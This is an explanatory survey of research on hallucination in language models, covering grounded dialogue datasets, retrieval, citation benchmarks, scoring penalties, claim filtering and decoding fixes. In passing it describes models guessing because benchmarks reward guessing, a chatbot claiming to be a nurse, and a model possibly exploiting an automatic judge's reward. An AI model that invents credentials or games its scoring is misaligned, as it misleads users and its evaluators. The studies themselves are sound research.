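Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, measured how often the wizards went beyond their evidence. Two linguists labelled 200 replies. They counted anything the passage didn't support as hallucination, including opinions, feelings and personal experiences. They found that 19.7 percent of the replies were entirely hallucinated and 42.3 percent were partly hallucinated, a total of 62 percent. Crowdworkers who labelled 4,000 replies put the total at 74.4 percent. Two similar collections, CMU-DoG (conversations about films) and TopicalChat, had rates of 66.5 and 63.9 percent.

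The XSum references had a similar problem, but there the journalists had added names and dates. Here, about half of the hallucinations were wizards talking about themselves, which the linguists called disclosure.

Dziri and colleagues then trained models on these conversations and had the linguists label 200 replies from each model. A reply is "uncooperative" if the passage supports it but it doesn't fit the conversation.

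| Replies written by | Hallucinated, fully or partly | Supported but uncooperative | Supported and cooperative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human wizards | 62.0% | 8.5% | 24.1% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 3.6% | 11.7% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 7.1% | 12.7% |
| GPT-2 with control codes | 36.0% | 42.0% | 19.5% |

GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, hallucinated clearly more often than the people it had learned from. DoHA, a version of BART that processes the passage and the conversation separately, also hallucinated more often than they did, but the difference could be due to chance. All the models used nucleus sampling, which produced the least faithful summaries in Wan and colleagues' comparison, so the decoding method may explain some of the extra hallucination.

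### Asking for a supported reply

The control codes in the last row come from Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*. They wanted a chatbot that never invents personal traits, but 44 percent of the human replies in the training data used the first person. Only 23 percent of the replies were supported according to an entailment model, so discarding the rest would have removed most of the data.

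Instead, they put three labels in front of each training example. The labels recorded whether the human reply avoided words such as "I" and "my", whether the share of its words found in the passage was high, medium or low, and whether the entailment model judged that the passage supported the reply. The dialogue model learned what kind of reply goes with each label. When it wrote new replies, they always set the labels to no first person, high overlap and entailment.

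Each label also affected the qualities the others were meant to control. With T5, asking only for replies without the first person raised the share that the entailment model classified as supported by the passage from 44.4 to 65.1 percent. Asking only for entailment raised that share to 80.0 percent, but it also led T5 to copy more. The share of words found in the passage rose from 63.9 to 77.7 percent, slightly above the 76.1 percent reached by asking only for overlap.

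People rated 100 replies per system on scales from 1 to 5. With all three labels, T5's faithfulness rose from 3.66 to 4.64 and its objectivity from 2.82 to 4.53, while fluency stayed at 5.00. But relevance to the conversation fell from 4.84 to 4.66. In one example of lost relevance, someone said their balance was so poor that even riding a bike was hard, and GPT-2 with control codes replied by copying a sentence about people using unicycles for activities similar to mountain biking.

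The loss looks much larger in the audit by Dziri and colleagues, where 42 percent of the replies with control codes were supported but uncooperative. Most of these copied large parts of the passage, and some copied it exactly. The audit used GPT-2 instead of the stronger T5 and asked annotators to classify replies instead of rating them, which may explain the difference. Even so, the codes raised the share of GPT-2's replies that were both supported and cooperative from 11.7 to 19.5 percent. Hallucination fell much more, from 81.2 to 36.0 percent, so that figure alone greatly overstates the improvement.

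Rashkin and colleagues also tried drawing up to ten replies until one passed all three checks. Combined with the codes, this brought relevance back to 4.82, but faithfulness was 4.42 instead of 4.64.

### Rewriting what the humans wrote

For *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) had ten trained crowdworkers go through 5,649 conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia and correct the replies of the wizard, who was now supposed to be a bot. The workers replaced any unsupported material with material from the passage, in their own words. If the passage didn't answer a question, they had the wizard admit not knowing and offer something relevant from the passage. They also added content to any empty replies, such as "That's nice".

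In one conversation, a learner who would love to surf but is terrified of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The passage defines surfing as riding the forward or deep face of a wave, usually toward the shore. The original wizard replies "I absolutely love to surf", calls it exhilarating and asks whether there are many sharks nearby. In the edited version, the wizard explains that a virtual bot can't surf, sympathizes about the sharks, and paraphrases the definition.

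The learner's next message, which asked where the wizard liked to surf, no longer made sense, so the editor changed it to a question about waves away from the ocean. The wizard's edited reply could answer this because the next passage mentions lakes and rivers. The wizard's original reply had described "a little hidden cove near me" and placed most surfing waves in the Pacific, although the passage mentions only "the ocean".

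The editors changed 84.7 percent of the wizards' replies and 28.1 percent of the learners' messages. New annotators checked 500 edited replies and found 94.4 percent faithful, compared with 20.9 percent of the original replies. The editors didn't achieve this by copying, since fragment density, which is high when a text copies long passages, was consistently low in the edited replies and often high in the originals. Word coverage stayed about the same.

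Dziri and colleagues then trained T5 on the original or the edited conversations. They also tried control codes, loss truncation (skipping training examples with high loss) and a contrastive method. The last of these uses a vector c for the passage and the conversation so far, a vector x⁺ for a faithful reply, and vectors x′ for all the candidates, which are the faithful reply and up to eight hallucinated ones:

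loss = −log [exp(c · x⁺) / Σ exp(c · x′)]

The loss falls as the faithful reply matches its context better than the hallucinated replies do. Three raters judged each of 200 replies per system. The last column is an automatic score of the word overlap between the reply and the passage.

| Training | Hallucinated | Cooperative | Abstractive | Engaging | Word overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
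| Original conversations | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.95 | 1.72 | 61.7 |
| Original, loss truncation | 42.5% | 2.87 | 1.87 | 1.83 | 65.0 |
| Original, control codes | 44.2% | 1.97 | 0.92 | 1.33 | 65.2 |
| Edited conversations | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.43 | 2.33 | 59.2 |
| Edited, control codes | 20.8% | 2.55 | 1.42 | 2.10 | 62.2 |
| Edited, contrastive method | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.92 | 2.60 | 55.8 |

On the original conversations, loss truncation and control codes reduced hallucination but increased overlap with the passage. Training on the edited conversations reduced hallucination much more and also slightly reduced overlap. The contrastive method had the lowest hallucination rate and the lowest overlap. Its hallucination rate was only 3.3 points lower than that of ordinary training on the edited conversations, but Dziri and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant. This is some of the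 best evidence so far that a model can become more faithful while copying less, though it required people to rewrite more than 21,000 replies.

The engagement scores are weaker evidence than they look, because raters scored only the replies they had already judged faithful. A charming reply about a hidden cove got no engagement score at all, so the table doesn't show which model people would rather talk to. It does show that the supported replies became livelier, and the training data explain why. Nearly all the supported replies in the original conversations only stated facts, whereas more than a third of the edited ones also asked a question. (The scale supposedly ran from 1 to 4, but one average is 0.92, so the scores are useful only for comparing systems.)

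Raters found hallucination in 23.2 percent of the replies from T5 trained on the edited conversations, but a classifier trained on the original and edited replies flagged only 4.3 percent. The classifier may have learned to recognize the editors' style as well as whether the evidence supports a reply.

The benefits carried over only partly to other kinds of conversation. On TopicalChat, the model trained on edited conversations hallucinated in 41.0 percent of its replies, compared with 71.4 percent for a model trained on TopicalChat itself. But it scored lower on engagement (2.20 compared with 2.56) and cooperation. On CMU-DoG, hallucination fell from 68.4 to 48.4 percent and engagement rose from 1.57 to 2.14.

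### Finding the evidence first

In all these experiments, the model received the right passage. A chatbot in ordinary use has to find it. Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, gave BART a search component that represents the conversation and each Wikipedia passage as vectors and retrieves the passages whose vectors match best. They compared several ways of using the results:

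- RAG-Sequence considers each document separately and scores whole replies.
- RAG-Token combines the documents at every word, so that P(word) = Σ P(document) × P(word given that document).
- RAG-Turn searches separately for each turn of the conversation. In the version shown here, it writes a candidate reply for each turn and then picks one.
- FiD-RAG processes each document separately but lets the model use all of them at once as it writes.

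Researchers from the same laboratory judged 100 replies per system, on topics absent from the training data.

| System | Documents | Hallucinated | Contains correct knowledge | Consistent | Engaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BART alone | 0 | 68.2% | 34.1% | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 80.2% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 85.3% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Turn | 5 | 21.0% | 94.0% | 84.0% | 85.0% |
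| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 90.1% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 87.6% | 81.4% |

When asked for a favorite Elvis song, BART without retrieval generated "Love Me Do", which is by the Beatles, and dated it to 1999. With FiD-RAG, the answer was "Heartbreak Hotel", correctly dated to 1956. Retrieval replaced the false details with true ones, which is better than just removing them.

Shuster and colleagues tested eight retrieval systems, and all were less engaging than BART alone. For RAG-Sequence, the 14-point gap is probably too large to be chance. These results suggest a small loss of conversational ability, although they conclude that factuality "does not seem to sacrifice conversational ability". Among the eight, systems that hallucinated more also tended to be more engaging (a correlation of about 0.66). The best counterexample is FiD-RAG with five documents, which had the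 fewest hallucinations, the highest consistency and about average engagement for a retrieval system.

FiD-RAG hallucinated more than twice as often with 25 documents as with five. RAG-Token also did slightly worse with 25. More documents give a model more chances to combine facts that don't belong together, such as one footballer's name and another's year of birth.

### Whether "I love to surf" is a hallucination

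These hallucination rates aren't comparable, partly because the studies treat personal remarks differently. Dziri and colleagues count unsupported opinions and experiences as hallucinations. Shuster and colleagues asked whether a reply got facts wrong or mixed up ideas, so "I love him too!" wouldn't normally count as a hallucination.

There is a good case for counting invented experiences as hallucinations, because they are false and can mislead. A chatbot has never surfed, and a reader who believed it had might go looking for the hidden cove. One model trained on the original conversations wrote "I'm a nurse and I know a lot about EMS" (emergency medical services), which could lead a reader to trust its medical advice.

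Feelings and opinions differ from factual claims. Dziri and colleagues labelled a reply as partly hallucinated when it called green "so nice to have" and then gave facts about merchants and bankers from the passage. The remark about green is unlikely to give anyone a false belief.

Applied literally, their definition would also reject their own edited replies, because it requires the passage to imply the whole reply. The passage about surfing doesn't imply that the wizard is a bot or is sorry about the sharks, and no passage can imply a question. The editors evidently used a more sensible rule, under which factual claims need support and anything the wizard says about itself must be true of a chatbot.

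Banning the first person is a cruder solution because it would also rule out "I don't know" and "I am a bot". Evaluations would be more informative if they reported invented experiences separately from unsupported claims about the world and left questions and expressions of sympathy out of the count. Excluding disclosures would roughly halve the audit's 62 percent figure, though some replies with disclosures also contained unsupported facts.

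### Follow-up questions with citations

Current chatbots are far more capable than these models, and people ask them harder questions. For *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two answers, another language model generates a follow-up question. The tested model has to cite a source for its factual claims, except in the programming conversations.

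An automatic judge then searches the web, opens the cited sources (including PDFs) and checks whether each source exists and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For example, a model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A true claim with a wrong citation counts as a hallucination, so the hallucination rates don't show how many claims are false.

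In programming, the judge checks for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist, and an answer with even one counts as hallucinated. The scores below are percentages of claims in the first three fields and of whole answers in programming. They were published in February 2026 and predate the newest models.

| Model | Law | Medicine | Research | Programming | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
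| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 31.7% | 61.9% |

Web search helped most with research and medicine. It made no clear difference to GPT-5.2 in law or to Opus in programming. It also did much more to reduce bad references than to reduce claims that the cited sources didn't support. On research questions, GPT-5.2's rate of bad references fell from 28.1 to 6.4 percent, while its share of unsupported claims fell only from 73.8 to 51.6 percent. For Opus, that share fell from 83.9 to 29.5 percent.

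Part of Opus's advantage may come from easier sources. Fan and colleagues found that it cited encyclopedias much more often, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open from the links. Encyclopedias are easier to report accurately, but a research question may require the paper. The judge is also imperfect. On about 120 claims from research answers, it agreed with human annotators 97.0 percent of the time about references and 87.9 percent about content.

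When models had to cite sources, they hallucinated more in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, since each answer depends on the whole conversation so far. Between 3 and 20 percent of the wrong references in first answers reappeared later, so some errors do carry over, but follow-up questions may also be harder. Hallucination fell in programming, where the questions became narrower as the conversation went on. Correcting the first answer before asking the second question would show how much of the increase comes from earlier mistakes.

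According to HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, the benchmark measures only ungrounded factual mistakes. Nobody rated whether the answers were engaging or useful.

The scores don't reward detail either. Fan and colleagues recognize that a model can look more accurate by making fewer, less informative claims. They judge five randomly chosen claims per answer to reduce this problem, but sampling doesn't remove it. Suppose one answer makes five cautious claims, all supported, and another makes 40, of which 36 are supported. On average, the first will score 0 percent for unsupported claims and the second 10 percent, although the second contains about seven times as many supported claims.

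## Answers from memory

When people ask a question without supplying a document, the model must rely on what it learned in training. It can still avoid errors by declining to answer or by leaving claims out. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

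Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it never learned. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess anyway in large part because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guessed birthday has about one chance in 365 of scoring and loses no points when it is wrong, so a model that always guesses will outscore one that has learned the same facts but answers "I don't know" to the rest. Of the ten widely used tests the researchers reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

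OpenAI's announcement of the paper included results for two of its models on SimpleQA's factual questions. The last two columns show what each model would score per 100 questions with a penalty of one or three points per wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |

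By the usual score, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

### Penalizing wrong answers

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs c points and declining scores zero. If the model has a probability p of being right, then

expected score for answering = p − c(1 − p)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75 percent. A model that is 90 percent confident has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points, while one that is 60 percent confident has an expected score of 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and should decline. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50 percent, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90 percent. Most tests have no penalty, so the threshold is zero and any guess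 that might be right raises the expected score.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the question. They also want the main tests that developers compete on to use this scoring, because a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing.

Any particular penalty for wrong answers is arbitrary, and a harsh one favors declining to answer. At a penalty of 3, GPT-5-thinking-mini would have scored higher on SimpleQA by declining every question. But the right penalty depends on the use. A wrong drug dose can do more harm than no answer, while a wrong guess at a half-remembered film title wastes a few seconds of the reader's time. Stating the penalty lets one model handle both cases, and evaluators can check whether it declines more often as the penalty rises.

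A more serious difficulty is that the model needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right. If its confidence is 90 percent but it is right only half the time, its expected score is 0.6 points per answer, but it actually loses one point per answer on average. Unlike ordinary scoring, the penalty reveals this overconfidence, but it doesn't correct it.

Models also make some errors when they have the knowledge they need. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled out one of them. In their example, the model must choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the important modern physicist who was not the author of special relativity. It may choose Einstein because it strongly associates his name with relativity. On 2,925 such questions, eight configurations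 of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5 and 37.2 percent of the time. Many of these errors occurred even though the same model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. A model may therefore make this kind of mistake instead of declining to answer.

It is also uncertain how much new scoring rules would change the models. A test influences a model only if the model's developer trains or selects models to do well on it. Kalai and colleagues support their proposal with reasoning about incentives rather than an experiment. Some newer tests let models decline to answer. For example, one index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, includes a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam with an option to decline.

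### What AA-Omniscience measures

The same company runs a test that penalizes wrong guesses. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it as a measure of whether a model can recall facts and abstain when its knowledge is insufficient. The questions cover business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports three numbers:

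accuracy = right answers / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined)

net score = accuracy − share of all questions answered wrongly, in points

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 40, its hallucination rate is 10/50, or 20 percent. This differs from the share of its answers that were wrong, which is 10/60, or about 17 percent.

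Suppose a second model answers 80 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 10. Its hallucination rate is 10/20, or 50 percent. It made as many errors as the first model and answered 30 more questions correctly, yet its rate is two and a half times as high. The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so a knowledgeable model can have a high rate and still rarely mislead anyone. A model that knows little can also have a low rate, and one that declines every question has a rate of zero. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis ranking listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, 1 percent, though a model that small is unlikely to be a good source of facts.

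Accuracy is therefore essential for interpreting the latest results. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 11 percent, the second lowest of any model. The lowest was 4 percent, for Google's less knowledgeable Gemini 4 Argon. (In November, Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, attributed a rate of 4.2 percent to Carbon. That conflicts with the company's own figure and is much closer to Argon's.)

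In the table below, the figures marked "about" and those in the last column are calculated from the published figures. The last column shows the net score if each wrong answer lost three points instead of one.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Net score | With a penalty of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 | about 44 |
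| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 | about 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 | about 42 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% | 46 | about 2 |

Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score, but in every 100 questions Fable 5.1 gets 20 more right and about 20 more wrong. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and the last column shows how much the ranking depends on that. These figures don't predict how the models would behave under the harsher rule, since a model told about a penalty of 3 might answer less often.

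Carbon's higher rate is reasonable given the right answers it adds to Argon's. Per 100 questions, it gives about ten more right answers and two or three more wrong ones, so roughly 80 percent of the additional answers are right. By the earlier formula, answers that are right this often are just worth giving even when a wrong one loses three points.

OpenAI's newest models guess more than Google's. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a hallucination rate of 50 percent, but the new model doesn't necessarily make more errors, because a more accurate model has fewer remaining questions to get wrong.

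Scores from different versions of the test can't be safely compared. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15 percent for Argon on the version in use in September. A month later, on v1.1, Argon's rate was 4 percent, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed. Even so, models have clearly improved since the test launched in November 2025, when, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the best models had net scores only slightly above zero.

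### Long answers contain many claims

A model can withhold a short answer it is likely to get wrong, but a biography may contain thirty statements, some right and some wrong, and declining to write it would discard the right ones too. Researchers therefore split a long answer into claims and check each one. FActScore, a 2023 test built on biographies, measures an answer's precision, which is the share of its claims that a reference text supports.

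A model asked about Robert Stevenson might write, "Robert Stevenson was a Scottish engineer who worked on the Bell Rock Lighthouse. He was born in Glasgow in 1776, and the novelist Robert Louis Stevenson was his grandson." Four of its five claims are right (he was born in 1772), so the answer's precision is 80 percent. The answer "Robert Stevenson was an engineer" has a precision of 100 percent but is much less useful.

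Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*, add a measure of content. They choose a number K of correct claims that a reader would want, and define recall as the number of correct claims divided by K, with a maximum of 1. The harmonic mean of precision and recall gives a single score. These invented answers show how it works:

| Answer | Claims | Correct | Precision | Score with K = 5 | Score with K = 20 |
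| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short and careful | 5 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Long and mostly right | 25 | 20 | 80% | 89% | 89% |
| Long and careless | 40 | 20 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

A reader who wants five facts should prefer the short answer, and one who wants 20 should prefer the long one. The score depends on a choice about what the reader needs, as does the penalty for a wrong answer.

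This kind of recall counts every correct claim, useful or not, including "Stevenson was a man" and true statements about other lighthouses. A better measure would list the facts that matter for the question and count how many the answer includes, as some evaluations of summaries do. Omissions are a practical problem even in the newest models. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a set of questions about software code, because it was more likely to leave out key facts.

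### Rewarding detail and relevance

Training a model for higher precision can teach it to write less, much as an entailment reward shortened summaries. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a model to reason before giving long factual answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, they report that reinforcement learning with precision as the only reward led to answers that were less detailed or less relevant to the question.

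Their solution was a reward with three parts. The first is precision, the second grows with the number of correct claims, and the third depends on relevance. In outline,

reward = precision + a × log(1 + correct claims) + b × relevance

where a and b set the importance of detail and relevance. Compare an answer with two claims, both correct, with one that has 20 claims, of which 16 are correct. Precision alone gives them 1.0 and 0.8, so training would favor the short one. If a is 0.2 and both are equally relevant, the detail term adds 0.22 to the first and 0.57 to the second, and the longer answer wins by 1.37 to 1.22. The logarithm makes each further claim worth less than the one before, so adding claims eventually stops compensating for a loss of precision.

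Without the relevance term, a model could still raise its reward by adding true but irrelevant statements. To prevent this, a language model judge compares the new answer with the original model's and decides which better answers the question.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, the level of detail rose by 23 percent, and the answers were no less helpful overall. A model can't achieve this combination by saying less. The result resembles what Pham and colleagues found for answers written from retrieved passages, where a reward that excluded copied and empty sentences produced more supported sentences.

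However, automatic judges provided both the reward and the main results, so a model could also have scored well by learning to exploit their mistakes. Human ratings of the same answers would show how much of the gain readers would notice. The test also used a small model with a high initial error rate, which left more room for improvement than a current leading model would.

### Removing claims until a guarantee holds

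Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, leave the model unchanged and delete its doubtful claims afterwards. Their method can promise, for instance, that at least 80 percent of its answers will contain no wrong claim at all. With 49 practice questions, it works like this:

1. The model answers the questions, and a program splits each answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score. One such score is how often the claim recurs when the model answers the same question again.
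2. People mark each claim right or wrong. For each answer, the researchers note the confidence of the highest-scoring wrong claim, or zero if there is none. A filter must remove everything up to this level to make the answer entirely correct.
3. They sort the 49 levels and use the 40th lowest as the threshold.
4. In each new answer, the program deletes every claim at or below the threshold, and a language model joins the rest into a text.

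The guarantee depends on where a new answer's level ranks among those of the practice answers. This level, which is unknown, is the one at which the answer's last wrong claim would disappear. If the new question is of the same kind as the practice questions, the level is equally likely to take any of the 50 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 40 in 50 chance of being among the 40 lowest. If it is, the threshold removes every wrong claim. With n practice answers and a permitted failure rate of α, the threshold is the level in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

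The proof doesn't require good confidence scores or any knowledge of how the model works. Bad scores are costly in another way, because the threshold then has to be high and removes many correct claims. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the claims about Stevenson have these invented scores:

| Claim | Confidence | Correct? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scottish engineer | 0.98 | Yes | Kept |
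| Worked on the Bell Rock Lighthouse | 0.95 | Yes | Kept |
| Grandfather of Robert Louis Stevenson | 0.90 | Yes | Kept |
| Born in Glasgow | 0.65 | Yes | Deleted |
| Born in 1776 | 0.60 | No | Deleted |

The answer is now correct, but it has lost a correct claim along with the wrong one. Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on biographies, short factual questions and mathematics problems, and report that it could guarantee 80 to 90 percent correctness while keeping most of the original output. A stricter guarantee requires deleting more, and at the extreme the program deletes everything, because an empty answer contains no errors and so counts as correct.

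The guarantee applies to the average over all questions of the kind tested, so a method that is right 95 percent of the time about famous people and 65 percent of the time about obscure ones would meet an 80 percent guarantee if the two groups were equally common. Someone asking about an obscure engineer would get a correct answer much less often than the 80 percent figure suggests. The guarantee also does not cover errors the model makes in the final step, when it joins the remaining claims, or the damage that deletion can do to a text. For example, a mathematical solution may make no sense without one of its steps.

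### Stopping one error from leading to another

Deleting claims can't recover what the model would have written if it hadn't made the first mistake. Each word depends on the words before it, so a false claim can lead to others. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this by having models write long answers and having Claude check every claim with web search. In answers from Qwen3 8B that contained both supported and unsupported claims, a claim was unsupported 50 percent of the time right after an unsupported claim and 29 percent of the time right after a supported one. For the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, the figures were 80 and 74 percent.

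Chakrabarti concludes that "bigger language models are less reliable", but this is true only in the sense that their error rate rises proportionally more over the course of an answer. On one collection of open-ended questions, the smallest Qwen3 model's error rate rose from 63 percent at the start of an answer to about 72 percent at the end, while the largest model's rose from 11 to about 28 percent. The largest model was still much more accurate at the end of its answers than the smallest was at the start.

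Chakrabarti then tried to reduce the errors while a model was writing. A larger model, usually from the same family, reads the text so far and calculates its own probabilities for the next token. For each candidate token, the program computes

δ = log(smaller model's probability / larger model's probability)

The average of δ shows how much the two models disagree overall. Its variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, is high when the smaller model greatly overrates a few tokens. Whenever the larger model is unusually confident of a token that the smaller one underrates, the program adjusts the smaller model's probabilities for a short stretch of text:

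new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−λ(δ − μ)² + νδ)

where μ is the average of δ. The program chooses λ to reduce the variance, by half in the best settings, and ν to keep the average unchanged. With invented probabilities for Stevenson's birthplace, the effect is surprising:

| Token | Larger model | Smaller model, before | Smaller model, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glasgow | 80% | 55% | 32% |
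| Edinburgh | 19.9% | 35% | 63% |
| Boston | 0.1% | 10% | 5% |

The adjustment halves the chance of "Boston", to which the larger model gives almost no probability, but it also makes the correct answer less likely because the average must stay fixed. Chakrabarti chose this rule so that the larger model wouldn't simply supply its answers. The experiment therefore tests whether avoiding wild choices helps by itself.

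The adjustments seemed to help considerably. Chakrabarti tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on answers of about 256 tokens, and adjusted an average of 16 to 48 tokens per answer. The error rates below cover the part of each answer after the first adjustment.

| Model | Unsupported claims, before and after | Reduction | Claims per answer, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
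| Llama 3.2 1B | 54.4% / 21.6% | 60% | 6.69 / 6.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.7% / 11.9% | 74% | 8.30 / 7.91 |
| Qwen3 4B | 37.4% / 21.9% | 41% | 8.52 / 8.19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.6% / 39.4% | 35% | 7.68 / 7.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 34.6% / 12.8% | 63% | 8.48 / 7.65 |
| Qwen3 14B | 21.9% / 8.8% | 60% | 8.25 / 8.60 |

Unsupported claims fell by 35 to 74 percent, while answer length changed by at most half a percent and the number of claims changed by −9.7 to +4.2 percent. Chakrabarti says the changes in the number of claims have no direction, but the number fell for five of the six models. Those drops are too small to explain the fall in unsupported claims. If the error rates apply to whole answers, the number of supported claims rose for every model, even Qwen3 8B, which lost the most claims overall but went from about 5.5 to 6.7 supported claims per answer.

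The size of the gain is less certain. For each model, Chakrabarti tried several settings and reported the best one, using the same answers to choose the setting and measure the gain, which tends to exaggerate the effect. The Qwen3 and OLMo results come from only 20 to 23 answers each, and for Qwen3 4B the 95 percent interval for the reduction runs from 2 to 31 percentage points. For Llama 3.2 1B, comparing the answers in pairs gives a reduction of 25 points instead of the 33 in the table. Nobody checked Claude's verdicts by hand or rated how well the adjusted answers read.

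The baseline also used random sampling, which picks improbable tokens more often than greedy decoding does. In earlier experiments with summaries, sampling was less faithful than greedy decoding, so always taking the most probable token might have removed some of the same errors without a second model. Anyone who can run the larger model at every step could also have it write the answer. Chakrabarti therefore presents the result as an upper limit for methods of this kind, not as a practical way to generate text.

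A second experiment was meant to show that errors lead directly to further errors. Chakrabarti selected answers with two consecutive unsupported claims and made the adjustment only between them. This prevented 21 to 60 percent of the second errors. But because every selected answer had a second error, some of these errors would have disappeared if the text had been generated again without the adjustment. By the figures above, Qwen3 8B's next claim after an unsupported one is supported half the time, and the adjustment prevented only 33 to 39 percent of its second errors. An equally large random change in the same place would show how much of the effect came from the reduced variance.

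The study does reveal a weakness in methods that rely on a model's own confidence. Chakrabarti sampled 25 answers to each question and measured how much they disagreed about each unsupported claim. For four Qwen3 models, disagreement was 28 to 34 percent lower for errors that directly followed another error than for the first error in a run, and these later errors were nearly four times as common as first errors. Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee would still hold, because it allows for bad confidence scores, but their filter would have to delete more correct claims to catch the later errors.

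## Current models writing from supplied documents

A model writing from a document supplied by the user can still distort it, add to it, or leave out what the user wanted, but most of its errors no longer come from gaps in its knowledge. Two public benchmarks compare current models on this kind of writing, and they treat cautious answers differently.

### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding gives a model a long document and a request for a detailed answer based only on that document. Language models judge the answer in two stages. They first decide whether it meets the request. If it does, they check whether the document supports everything in it. The score is the percentage of answers that pass both stages. Google DeepMind (2025) released the current version in December 2025. Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, runs the tests and keeps some of the tasks private.

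If a user asks what happened to the passengers in our ferry story, the answer "There was an incident involving a ferry" is fully supported but fails at the first stage. "I don't know" also fails there, so a model gains nothing by refusing to answer or by answering vaguely.

Caution still helps answers that meet the request, because a single unsupported statement fails the whole answer. If each statement independently has a 99 percent chance of being supported, an answer with 10 statements passes 90 percent of the time and one with 30 passes 74 percent.

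*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models. The table shows nine of them, with their scores on a separate test of factual questions answered from memory. Most margins of error are about two points.

| Model | Writing from a document | Answering from memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
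| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
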